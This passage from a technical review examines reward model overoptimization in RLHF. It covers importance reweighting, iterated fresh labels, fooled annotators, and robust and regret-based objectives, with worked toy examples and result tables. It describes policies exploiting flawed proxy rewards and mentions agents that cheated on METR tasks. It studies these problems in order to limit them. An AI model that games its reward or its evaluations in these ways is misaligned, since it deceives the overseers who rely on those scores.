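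The analysis uses one temperature to find the direction and another for the deployed policy. The first must stay above a constant that does not grow with the number of dimensions, because a lower temperature would concentrate training on a few misleading high-reward samples. The deployment temperature can then be lower, which lets the policy pursue reward more strongly but also amplifies errors in the fit. So only a certain range of deployment temperatures works, and that range shrinks when the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model. The analysis assumes a polynomial reward with an upper limit and numerical labels rather than comparisons, so it explains a mechanism but does not give a temperature to use for a language model.

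In the four-response example, the choice of weights has a large effect on the mean squared error of the same reward model. The table gives this error at β = 1/3, when the model's score is wrong only for Exploit, by six points.

| Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0036 |
| Tilt by the true reward | 0.00000015 |
| Tilt by the proxy reward | 7.8 |

Tilting by the true reward makes the reward model look better than the ordinary test does, because an exploit has a low true reward and gets almost no weight. Tilting by the proxy measures the error on the responses the optimized policy gives. Weights based on true labels will therefore help a reward model rank good responses, but a developer worried about overrated bad responses needs weights based on the proxy, even though their theoretical guarantees are weaker.

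Aminian and colleagues define a different weighted error, $\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t\delta^2}\big]$, which puts the squared error in the exponent. At $t=0$ it is the ordinary mean squared error, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest squared error on any response. In the example it rises from 0.0036 at $t=0$ to 17.6 at $t=0.5$. The measure is cautious because it counts large errors even on responses the optimizer moves away from.

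*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which held-out accuracy barely reflects a serious error in the reward model. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second 1,000 times but the first and third only once, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The third option wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the fitted reward model places it infinitely far above the first, and the optimized policy converges on the third option, whose true reward is 0. This mistake makes the model misrank only about one pair in 1,000 on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions, so its accuracy hardly changes.

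Held-out tests still have some use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss reach about the same gold score at $n=1{,}000$, whatever their size and amount of data. This suggests that validation loss can rank reward models trained on the same kind of data from the same gold model, but it doesn't provide a limit on how far a policy may safely move against any one of them.

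### Long agent tasks

The published curves above all come from single responses to single prompts, and do not cover agents that work for hours and produce far longer sequences. A drift of 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens of an agent's own output adds up to 1,000 nats. That figure cannot be compared with the 10 or 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed for a 256-token conversation, because most of it could be harmless changes in wording. A developer who keeps the reference model can compute the KL for a trajectory in the same way as for a response, by running the reference model over the agent's transcripts.

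The figures available for agents are of a different kind. In June 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate changes many-fold depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated, and METR does not consider it robust.

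This gap is the difference between two scores of the same model's behavior, so the divergence between the distributions behind the two estimates is zero. The gap shows that the proxy, a task marked as complete, differs from what the evaluators wanted on behavior the model actually produces. A distance bound tries to limit this discrepancy indirectly. The gap does not show how far training moved the model from its reference, or whether the model would have cheated before training.

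### Comparing peaks across methods and tasks

Researchers would need to measure the peak for several methods on one scale to find out whether a developer can choose a safe distance in advance. They would fix a reference policy, train reward models on different amounts of human preference data, and optimize against each with best-of-$n$, PPO and a direct alignment method. At regular distances from the reference policy, they would save the optimized policy and have people judge new responses from it. For each saved policy, they would report the KL computed exactly at each token, the KL between the distributions of proxy scores, and the reward model's error on the policy's responses. They would then repeat the study on long agent tasks, summing the log ratio over whole trajectories.

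Labels are the main cost. About 2,000 judgments per saved policy would measure a win rate with a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Five reward models, three methods and ten distances would require 300,000 judgments, as many as the largest synthetic dataset of Aouad and colleagues contains. If the peaks fell at the same KL between score distributions for every method, a developer could measure the peak cheaply with best-of-$n$ and use it as the limit for reinforcement learning. If the peaks still fell at different KLs, a radius measured on one method or task would not apply to another, and only fresh judgments of the current policy could show whether that policy had gone too far.

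## Whether re-estimation keeps pace with the policy

Collecting new judgments for every policy is slow and expensive, so developers would like to get more use out of the ones they have. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which a developer collects all the preference data before training, from online RLHF, in which the developer keeps collecting data as the policy changes. An offline developer can still update the reward model by reweighting the old comparisons. The evidence for collecting new labels is stronger than the evidence for reweighting, but in the main experiments on both methods, the same model supplies the labels and judges the results.

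### Refitting a predictor in materials design

Designers of proteins and materials face the same problem. They train a predictor on laboratory measurements, then search for designs that score well under it, and the search leaves the region that the measurements cover. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, proposed refitting the predictor at every step of the search without any new measurements. If $p_0$ is the distribution of the measured designs and $p_t$ the distribution that the search samples at step $t$, the refitted predictor gives measurement $i$ the weight

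$$w_i=\frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}.$$

The weighted average over old measurements is then an unbiased estimate of the average over the new designs. A simple predictor can't fit well everywhere, and the weights make it fit best in the region the search is currently exploring.

They tested this on 21,263 superconducting materials, searching for a high critical temperature, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. A model fitted to all the data supplied the temperatures treated as true, and the predictor learned from simulated materials resembling the bottom 80%. Refitting with the weights raised the median true temperature of the selected designs for all six search methods. For a method with a built-in trust region, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share of selected designs that beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. A method without a trust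 region moved so far from the data that its typical prediction error reached 27,493 kelvin, and refitting only cut this to about 9,500.

### Importance weights for reward models

Ackermann and colleagues apply the same correction to RLHF because, as noted earlier, even unlimited labels from the first policy do not give the best reward model for later ones. Each label compares two responses, so its weight is a product of two ratios:

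$$w(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A developer who has both policies can compute this exactly. Suppose no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison's loss exceeds $C$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the refitted model's loss on the current policy's responses is then within

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_N+WC\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\log\tfrac{2}{\eta}}$$

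of the best that any parameters could achieve. Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound goes to zero with more data, but it grows in proportion to $W$.

Retraining after every policy update would be impractical, so the method retrains after every $k$ updates, which in the language-model runs meant every 100,000 training samples. At each retraining, it also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labeled 278,496 pairs of responses from the first policy and later judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the data set's reference response. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with a method related to PPO. All but the first row come from a single run.

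| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary RL | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

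The gains from retraining are large on summaries and small on chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes and needed no new labels.

The evidence that the weights produced these gains is much weaker. In a single-run ablation with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the moving KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The moving reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from noise, since results for this model had a standard deviation of two to three points between runs. PPO with a weaker KL penalty and a fixed reference did not match the full method, so a looser penalty alone does not explain the gain.

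The weights were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues changed the denominator so that no ratio could exceed 10, then raised the ratios to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. No comparison could have a weight above $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$, and a pair that the new policy made $e^{100}$ times less likely still had a weight of about 0.9. The ablation has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the correction has any effect beyond that of refitting the model to the same data.

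### When the old labels contain nothing like the new outputs

A language model gives every string some probability, so in principle the weights are always defined. But reweighting a finite sample only works if the sample contains the responses that need more weight. In the four-response example, the policy at β = 1/3 makes Exploit 2,179 times as likely as the reference does. A sample of 1,000 pairs from the reference has an 82% chance of containing no Exploit. Such a sample has no information about Exploit, so no weighting of its pairs can lower Exploit's score.

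Even when the sample does contain a few, the weighted data are worth very little. As given earlier, $N$ reweighted labels are worth $N/(1+\chi^2)$ new ones. For pairs, the two ratios multiply, so $N$ reweighted pairs are worth $N/(1+\chi^2)^2$ new ones. With a chi-squared divergence of 477, all 278,496 pairs in an experiment as large as Ackermann and colleagues' would be worth about 1.2 pairs from the new policy.

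Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest monitoring the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, and not refitting when it gets too small. This works if the sample includes the rare responses with very large weights. If the 1,000 pairs contain no Exploit, the formula gives an effective size of about 42, so the warning fails even though the correct figure is below 0.01.

Flattening the weights cannot solve this problem, because it reduces the noise by moving back toward the uncorrected reward model. Collecting new labels does solve it, since 100 pairs from the β = 1/3 policy would contain about 44 Exploits, as many as about 218,000 pairs from the reference policy. Reweighting can still help when the old data include every relevant kind of response and the reward model is too simple to score them all correctly.

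### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

Another way to update the reward model without new labels is to give it information from inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's hidden states, the vectors a network computes for each token on the way to its output. A small attention module feeds the last layer's hidden states into the reward model's scoring head, and training updates only the module and the head. For each prompt, the winner and loser in the training pair are the responses in a group that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest.

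On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark with an automatic judge, the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a smaller policy, the win rate on summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chatbot win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information.

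That accuracy concerns ordinary comparisons, however, and labels that a reward model gives itself cannot correct a ranking it has wrong. If it scores Exploit at 3 and Good at 1, it will label Exploit the winner, and training on that pair will widen the gap. The theory that Huang and colleagues offer has a similar gap. They bound the reward model's average error by

$$\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C+L\,\Delta,$$

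where γ is how closely the combined hidden states match an ideal representation, $C$ and $L$ are constants, and Δ is the total variation distance between the current and initial distributions. Without the hidden states, the first term is $C$. The method therefore improves the part of the bound that does not depend on the shift and leaves the part that grows with it unchanged.

Automatic labels on new responses have a related weakness. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples ten responses per prompt from the current policy, groups them by meaning and labels one from the largest group as the winner. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the method's average win rate was 57.1%, below ordinary PPO's 62.9%, though the method's win rate varied widely between runs. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, the policy gives Exploit 72% of the time, so the largest group would usually consist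 of Exploits and the method would label one of them as the winner.

### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether new labels solve the problem. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

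In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model each time, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances, however the researchers combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

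Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 labels did less well but still improved greatly on the first round, which also had 1,000 labels, so new labels help even when the amount of data stays the same. Some of the extra gain from pooling probably comes from quantity, because the last pooled reward model had 4,000 labels. More data also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where all of it came from the initial policy. Wolf and colleagues do not report a run with 4,000 labels from the initial policy, so the effect of having more labels is hard to separate from the effect of having newer ones. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, except with the larger models, where it came close to pooling.

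The choice of starting policy mattered as much. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A policy that always writes nearly the same answer also gives annotators little to compare. Scores improved steadily when rounds started partway between the original and latest policies, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

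Ackermann and colleagues got good results by continuing from the latest policy, which seems to contradict this. The difference may be how far each policy had been optimized before retraining. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL penalty 500 times as strong as Wolf and colleagues did, although the two reward scales may differ, and they retrained after a stage that had improved the policy. Wolf and colleagues let the first policy overoptimize before they collected new labels. If that explains the conflict, re-estimation has to happen before the policy collapses, and restarting is the remedy when re-estimation comes too late.

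### Comparing the distributions of proxy and gold scores

Average scores can hide errors in the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared whole distributions. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to have mean zero and variance one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(r,r')]+\mathbb E[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(r,s)].$$

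Here $r$ and $r'$ are proxy scores, $s$ and $s'$ are gold scores, and $k$ is close to one for similar numbers and close to zero for distant ones. If the two distributions are identical, the MMD is zero.

Within each round, the MMD fell at first, as the policy moved toward the responses that the reward model had learned from, then rose as the policy moved away from them. The rise was fastest in the first round. This is the clearest evidence on whether re-estimation keeps pace. A retrained reward model is accurate near the policy whose responses people labeled, but further optimization eventually moves the policy out of that region too.

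MMD compares the two sets of scores without matching them response by response. If gold scores are symmetric around their average, a proxy that reverses every ranking can have an MMD of zero even though it prefers the worst responses. A low MMD is therefore reassuring only alongside a high gold score, which is also reported for these experiments.

### How many labels each round needs

A rough calculation shows how the number of new labels needed depends on the size of the step. Suppose one round of optimization can make any response at most $g$ times as likely, and the developer labels $n$ responses after each round. By the same 95% rule as before, an exploit that goes unnoticed probably makes up less than $3/n$ of the responses, so the next round can raise its share to at most $3g/n$.

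With 1,000 labels and $g=10$, the limit is 3%. If the developer jumped straight to the β = 1/3 policy, where $g$ is 2,179, they would need about 218,000 labels for the same limit. The calculation assumes that one labeled exploit is enough to correct the reward model's score for all exploits of that kind. It also gives no useful limit at the distances in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, because a policy 200 nats from its reference makes some responses at least $e^{200}$ times as likely as the reference does. The improvement in that experiment must come from reward models that generalize from 1,000 labels to unlabeled responses.

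Choosing comparisons well can reduce the number of labels that re-estimation needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward and language models as each batch of human choices arrives, and use an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to pick informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect one million labels to match a billion. The tenfold saving is in the labels needed to reach a given policy quality, and it doesn't show whether the policy resists overoptimization. Part of the saving also comes from choosing informative comparisons rather than from using recent ones.

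Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct comparisons toward the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model with a fixed list of responses, total regret after $T$ comparisons grows like $T^{(b+1)/(b+2)}$, where $b>0$ sets the balance between reward and distribution shift. At $b=1$, the average regret per comparison falls like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

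### Raters who make the same mistake

New labels correct the reward model only if annotators recognize bad responses. Suppose some annotators mistakenly value Exploit at 3, the value the original reward model assigns, while the rest recognize its true value of −3. All annotators value Good at 1 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what a developer would learn from unlimited comparisons of Exploit with Good. The last column counts rounds of optimization with β = 1, starting from the original reference policy and resetting the reference after each round.

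| Annotators who are fooled | Exploit preferred to Good | Fitted score of Exploit | Rounds until Exploit is more common than Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | −3.0 | never |
| 30% | 28% | 0.04 | never |
| 70% | 62% | 1.5 | 14 |
| 100% | 88% | 3.0 | 4 |

Re-estimation works below a threshold of about 56%, even though many labels are wrong. Above that threshold, it slows the move toward Exploit but doesn't stop it, and more labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong score.

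Each round of re-estimation removes the exploits that annotators recognize, and the policy moves toward responses that both the proxy and the annotators overrate. The proxy score would then agree with new human judgments, and the developer might mistakenly conclude that overoptimization had ended.

Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues could have detected this, because the model that labeled their data also judged their results. Real annotators may be harder to fool than the table's worst case, but replacing them with a language model can be risky. In Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Llama-Nemotron, a developer who used Llama 405B's labels to correct the reward model would have missed most of the exploits that people caught.

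### A comparison that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of new labels, more labels and new weights by giving every method the same number of comparisons, say 4,000. One group of policies would use 4,000 labels from the initial policy and never update the reward model. A second would retrain the reward model on the same labels with equal weights, and a third with importance weights that are large enough to matter. A fourth would collect 1,000 labels from each of four successive policies. Every group would need the same KL penalty, reference and starting policy in each round. If the fourth group did no better than the first, the benefit in Wolf and colleagues' experiment would come mostly from having more data.

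The labels and the final judgments should come from different sources. Ordinary annotators with a few minutes per comparison could supply the labels, and experts with more time, or tasks with answers that a program can check, could supply the final judgments. Researchers would track how often the two disagree after each round. If disagreement stays flat while the proxy's error shrinks, re-estimation is keeping pace with the policy. If disagreement grows, the policy is learning to exploit the annotators, and the developer needs better annotators more than a faster re-estimation schedule.

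## What robustness costs in capability

Apart from new labels, which cost money, the protections reduce capability, meaning that the policy earns less true reward than it could have. The loss is largest when the proxy is right. If Exploit in the four-response example really deserved its score of 3, the tilt at β = 0.25 would earn 2.40 and the quantilizer at $q=0.1$ only 1.00. The size of the loss depends on the ambiguity set, on what the worst case measures, and above all on the radius.

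### Robust reward models at different radii

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) apply total variation DRO to the usual RLHF pipeline. They train the reward model against the worst distribution of comparisons within a radius ρ of the training data, then train the policy against the worst distribution of prompts within the same radius. The policy writes the responses in that second stage, so the ball covers changes in the prompts but not the changes in the responses that optimization causes.

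Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma 2B, a small open language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five runs, with standard errors for the overall average.

| Radius ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
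|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

Compared with ordinary training, the best radius gains 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, and doubling that radius loses 11.3 points. Even at the best radius, the hard chat score falls by 2.5 points while the reasoning score rises by 4.6. Given the standard errors, the fall is clearer than the rise.

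Mandal and colleagues emphasize the gains in reasoning, including a 23.4-point rise on one subset. That figure comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4, in which all seven reasoning subsets scored above 71%. Over five runs at the same radius, reasoning accuracy averaged 52.1%, 14.7 points below ordinary training.

They attribute the collapse at large radii to the size of the class of shifts that the model must handle. Label noise is another likely cause. Suppose annotators prefer one kind of response to another 90% of the time. Ordinary training then puts the two scores $\log 9$, or 2.2 points, apart. A total variation ball lets the adversary raise the share of labels favoring the less preferred kind from 10% to 10% plus ρ. At ρ = 0.2 the fitted gap shrinks to $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. At ρ = 0.4 the labels are evenly split, so the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring both kinds the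 same.

In this example, the whole radius is used up by disagreement among annotators, and none of it makes the model more robust to unfamiliar prompts. An ambiguity set that varied the prompts but kept the annotators' preferences on each prompt fixed would avoid this.

### Why the policy results do not show that robustness is free

Mandal and colleagues next trained policies with PPO on 5,000 items, using the reward model and the radius from each row. The scores hardly varied. On test data from the same source as the training data, ordinary PPO scored 59.8% and the six robust versions between 59.6% and 60.3%. On MT Bench, which differs from the training data, ordinary PPO scored 59.9% and the robust versions between 59.4% and 61.6%.

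The reward model trained at the largest radius, ρ = 1.0, did no better than guessing on RewardBench, yet the policy trained on it scored 59.8% and 59.6% on the two tests, about the same as ordinary PPO. Training probably changed these policies too little for the quality of the reward model to matter, so the similar scores may not show that robustness leaves a policy's capability intact. Mandal and colleagues also ran the policies on RewardBench, counting an answer as correct if the policy gave the better of two supplied responses the higher probability. This test gives little information about the responses the policy writes itself, which is where overoptimization would appear.

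When direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, was trained on all 400,000 comparisons, a radius of 0.8 raised its score on familiar data from 60.9% to 64.4% and its score on MT Bench from 61.1% to 63.5%. The same radius lowered the accuracy of the reward models by 18 points. The gain on familiar data suggests that reweighting made DPO a better training method here, since protection against a shift should not help when there is no shift. A developer could not have chosen the radius for DPO by tuning it on a reward model, even with the same data and the same base model.

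### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

The capability lost to robustness also depends on whether the objective is worst-case value or worst-case regret. Worst-case value counts only the policy's own reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimizes worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. If every policy does badly under a plausible reward function, that function lowers the worst-case value but adds little regret.

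One formulation puts a Wasserstein ball around the proxy in the space of reward functions. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, so for a prompt with $n$ possible responses the ball reduces to all reward vectors $s$ with $\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$, where $\hat r_i$ is the proxy reward of response $i$. The budget $\delta$ is the total error allowed across all responses to the prompt.

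An adversary who wants to lower the policy's value takes δ off the response that the policy gives most often. The robust policy therefore maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

and the solution gives equal probability to some number of top-scoring responses and none to the rest.

An adversary who wants to raise regret does best by adding δ to a single response $k$. The best policy under that reward would always give $k$ and earn $\hat r_k+\delta$, while the chosen policy gains only $\delta\pi_k$ from the change. The worst-case regret is therefore

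$$\max_k\big\{\hat r_k+\delta(1-\pi_k)\big\}-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the minimizer follows a water-filling rule. There is a threshold $t$, the water level, and every response except the top-scoring one gets probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(0,\;\hat r_i-t)}{\delta}.$$

The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. When the budget is small, the level is high and the policy always gives the top response. As the budget grows, the level falls and more responses receive some probability, starting with those that score closest to the top one.

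The table applies both rules to Exploit, Good and Plain, which have proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. The last two columns give the true reward if the proxy is exactly right and if Exploit is instead worth −3.

| Budget δ | Objective | Exploit | Good | Plain | True reward, proxy right | True reward, Exploit worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| 3 | regret | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.67 | −2.33 |
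| 3 | value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | regret | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 2.11 | −1.56 |
| 6 | value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

When the proxy is right, the regret policy keeps more of the reward than the value policy does. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is any increasing function of the proxy, the regret policy earns at least as much as the value policy at every budget. This is because the value penalty ignores which responses score highest, so it spreads probability more evenly than the ranking justifies.

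When the top-scoring response is an exploit, the order reverses and the regret policy does worse, because it relies on the ranking that the exploit has corrupted. At a budget of 6, the ambiguity set is just large enough to contain the true reward, but both policies do far worse than the reference policy, which earns 0.10. Neither objective refers to the reference policy. As the budget grows, both policies approach the uniform distribution, which earns −0.67 here.

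For text, the uniform distribution over all possible strings is not a safe fallback, because almost all of those strings are gibberish. Methods such as ORPO and the max-min method for correlated proxies measure error under the reference policy, so more pessimism generally moves the policy back toward the reference policy.

Wang and colleagues also compare worst-case value and regret as objectives among policies within a fixed distance of the reference. The bound for worst-case value grows with how much more often the best policy gives a response than that response appears in the data. The bound for regret depends on how much the policies that could plausibly be best differ. If they all give the same response half the time and it is rare in the data, that response adds nothing to the regret bound but may account for most of the value bound. If they favor different rare responses, the regret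 bound can be larger.

### A bonus for neglected responses and a growing budget

Nobody can list every response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues build the idea into group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in their runs, and rewards each by how far its score is above the group's average. They add a bonus to the proxy reward:

$$\hat r_i+\delta\,\sigma_i,\qquad \sigma_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i}{\tau}\right),$$

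where τ controls how widely the bonus is spread. The bonus goes mainly to responses that score highly and that the policy rarely gives.

Minimizing regret has the opposite effect to penalizing unfamiliar responses. Regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, and an exploit looks like a missed opportunity until somebody checks it. Under the reference policy in the four-response example, $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ is almost exactly 3 for Exploit and $1-0.1\delta$ for Good, so most of the bonus goes to Exploit.

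The budget grows as the policy moves:

$$\delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Donsker–Varadhan bound on the reward model's average error justifies the method. A policy near the reference can follow the proxy closely, while one further away has to hedge more. The objective has no KL penalty, so distance from the reference affects only how heavily the method relies on the proxy. Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not improve the proxy.

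The practical version of the bonus replaces each response's probability with its share of the group's total and weights each sample by the inverse of that share. If the least likely response in a group is 20 nats less likely than the most likely one, a gap that should be common among responses of 128 tokens, its weight dominates the sum that normalizes the bonuses. With a budget of 300, τ = 2 and proxy scores within four points of one another, every bonus is then below 0.0001, so the formula would leave GRPO almost unchanged. Unless the code computes these probabilities differently, the bonus seems unlikely to produce the reported gains.

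### Peak reward with and without protection

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters for 300 updates against a small proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. No run used a KL penalty. Besides PPO and GRPO, they tested value DRO, two reward-model ensembles, BSPO, which penalizes tokens outside the usual behavior, and InfoRM, which penalizes responses with unusual internal representations. The table gives each method's highest gold reward as a gain over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds.

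| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus to one response per group | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
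| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Value DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Only one protective method peaked above unprotected GRPO. Value DRO used the same proxy and training setup as GRPO, but its peak was 38% lower, so comparing the two gives this experiment's cleanest measurement of how much pessimism reduces capability.

The ensembles are harder to interpret because they used five other small reward models in place of the main proxy, and their lower peaks may be due to those models being weaker. The pessimistic ensemble did slightly better than the other, with 1.00 against 0.94, so subtracting the variance did not hurt performance here.

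The regret method beats GRPO by 0.16, partly because of the gold model. The 20,000 comparisons that trained the proxy were labeled with gold scores. Wang and colleagues also use the gold model to estimate the starting budget, tune the remaining settings and evaluate the results. They report searching 20 combinations of α and τ for the winning method, but list only one setting for each outside baseline. A developer without access to the true reward could not repeat that search.

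Peak reward also tends to make every method look better than it would in practice, because finding the peak requires the gold score. Wang and colleagues note that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far. A developer who stops too late might do better with a method that peaks lower but declines more slowly, which a table of peaks does not show.

They repeated the comparison with two other proxies. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, the methods' gold scores were much closer together, so robustness neither helped nor hurt much. With one that agreed 73.6% of the time, overoptimization was more severe and the scores differed more. They conclude that regret robustness helps most when the proxy is informative but flawed.

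### When the radius is too small or too large

A developer who has settled on a method still has to choose how much shift to prepare for. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss on a particular target distribution instead of on the worst one in the ball. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance from the source of the data to the target and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the radius, the bound for DRO is

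$$L\,\max(0,\,d-r)+\Lambda_r,$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is how much the worst distribution within radius $r$ raises the loss of the source-optimal decision. The bound for ordinary training is $Ld$. Until the ball reaches the target, a larger radius lowers one term and raises the other. After that it only adds to the cost.

Since $\Lambda_r$ can be as large as $Lr$, in some problems the DRO bound is never better than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues give an example where the loss is $|1-xz|$, the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and every training point is at $z=1$. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$. DRO makes the same choice at every radius below 1, but as the radius passes 1 it switches straight to $x=0$, where the loss is 1 whatever the data turn out to be.

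Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which has no radius. The user names an acceptable loss τ, and the method finds the decision with the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W(P,Q)\quad\text{for every distribution }P.$$

In the example, the protection reduces the loss only for some directions of shift. Accepting a loss of 0.4 on the training data leads to $x=0.6$. This lowers the loss from 1 to 0.2 if the target is $z=2$, but raises it from 0 to 0.4 if there is no shift and from 0.5 to 0.7 if the target is $z=0.5$.

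Li and colleagues find that DRO has the better bound when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, because the radius can be set to that size. Satisficing has the better bound when the direction is known but the size of the shift is badly underestimated. The assumed size must be at most a fraction $1-k/L$ of the actual size, which is 40% when $k=0.6L$.

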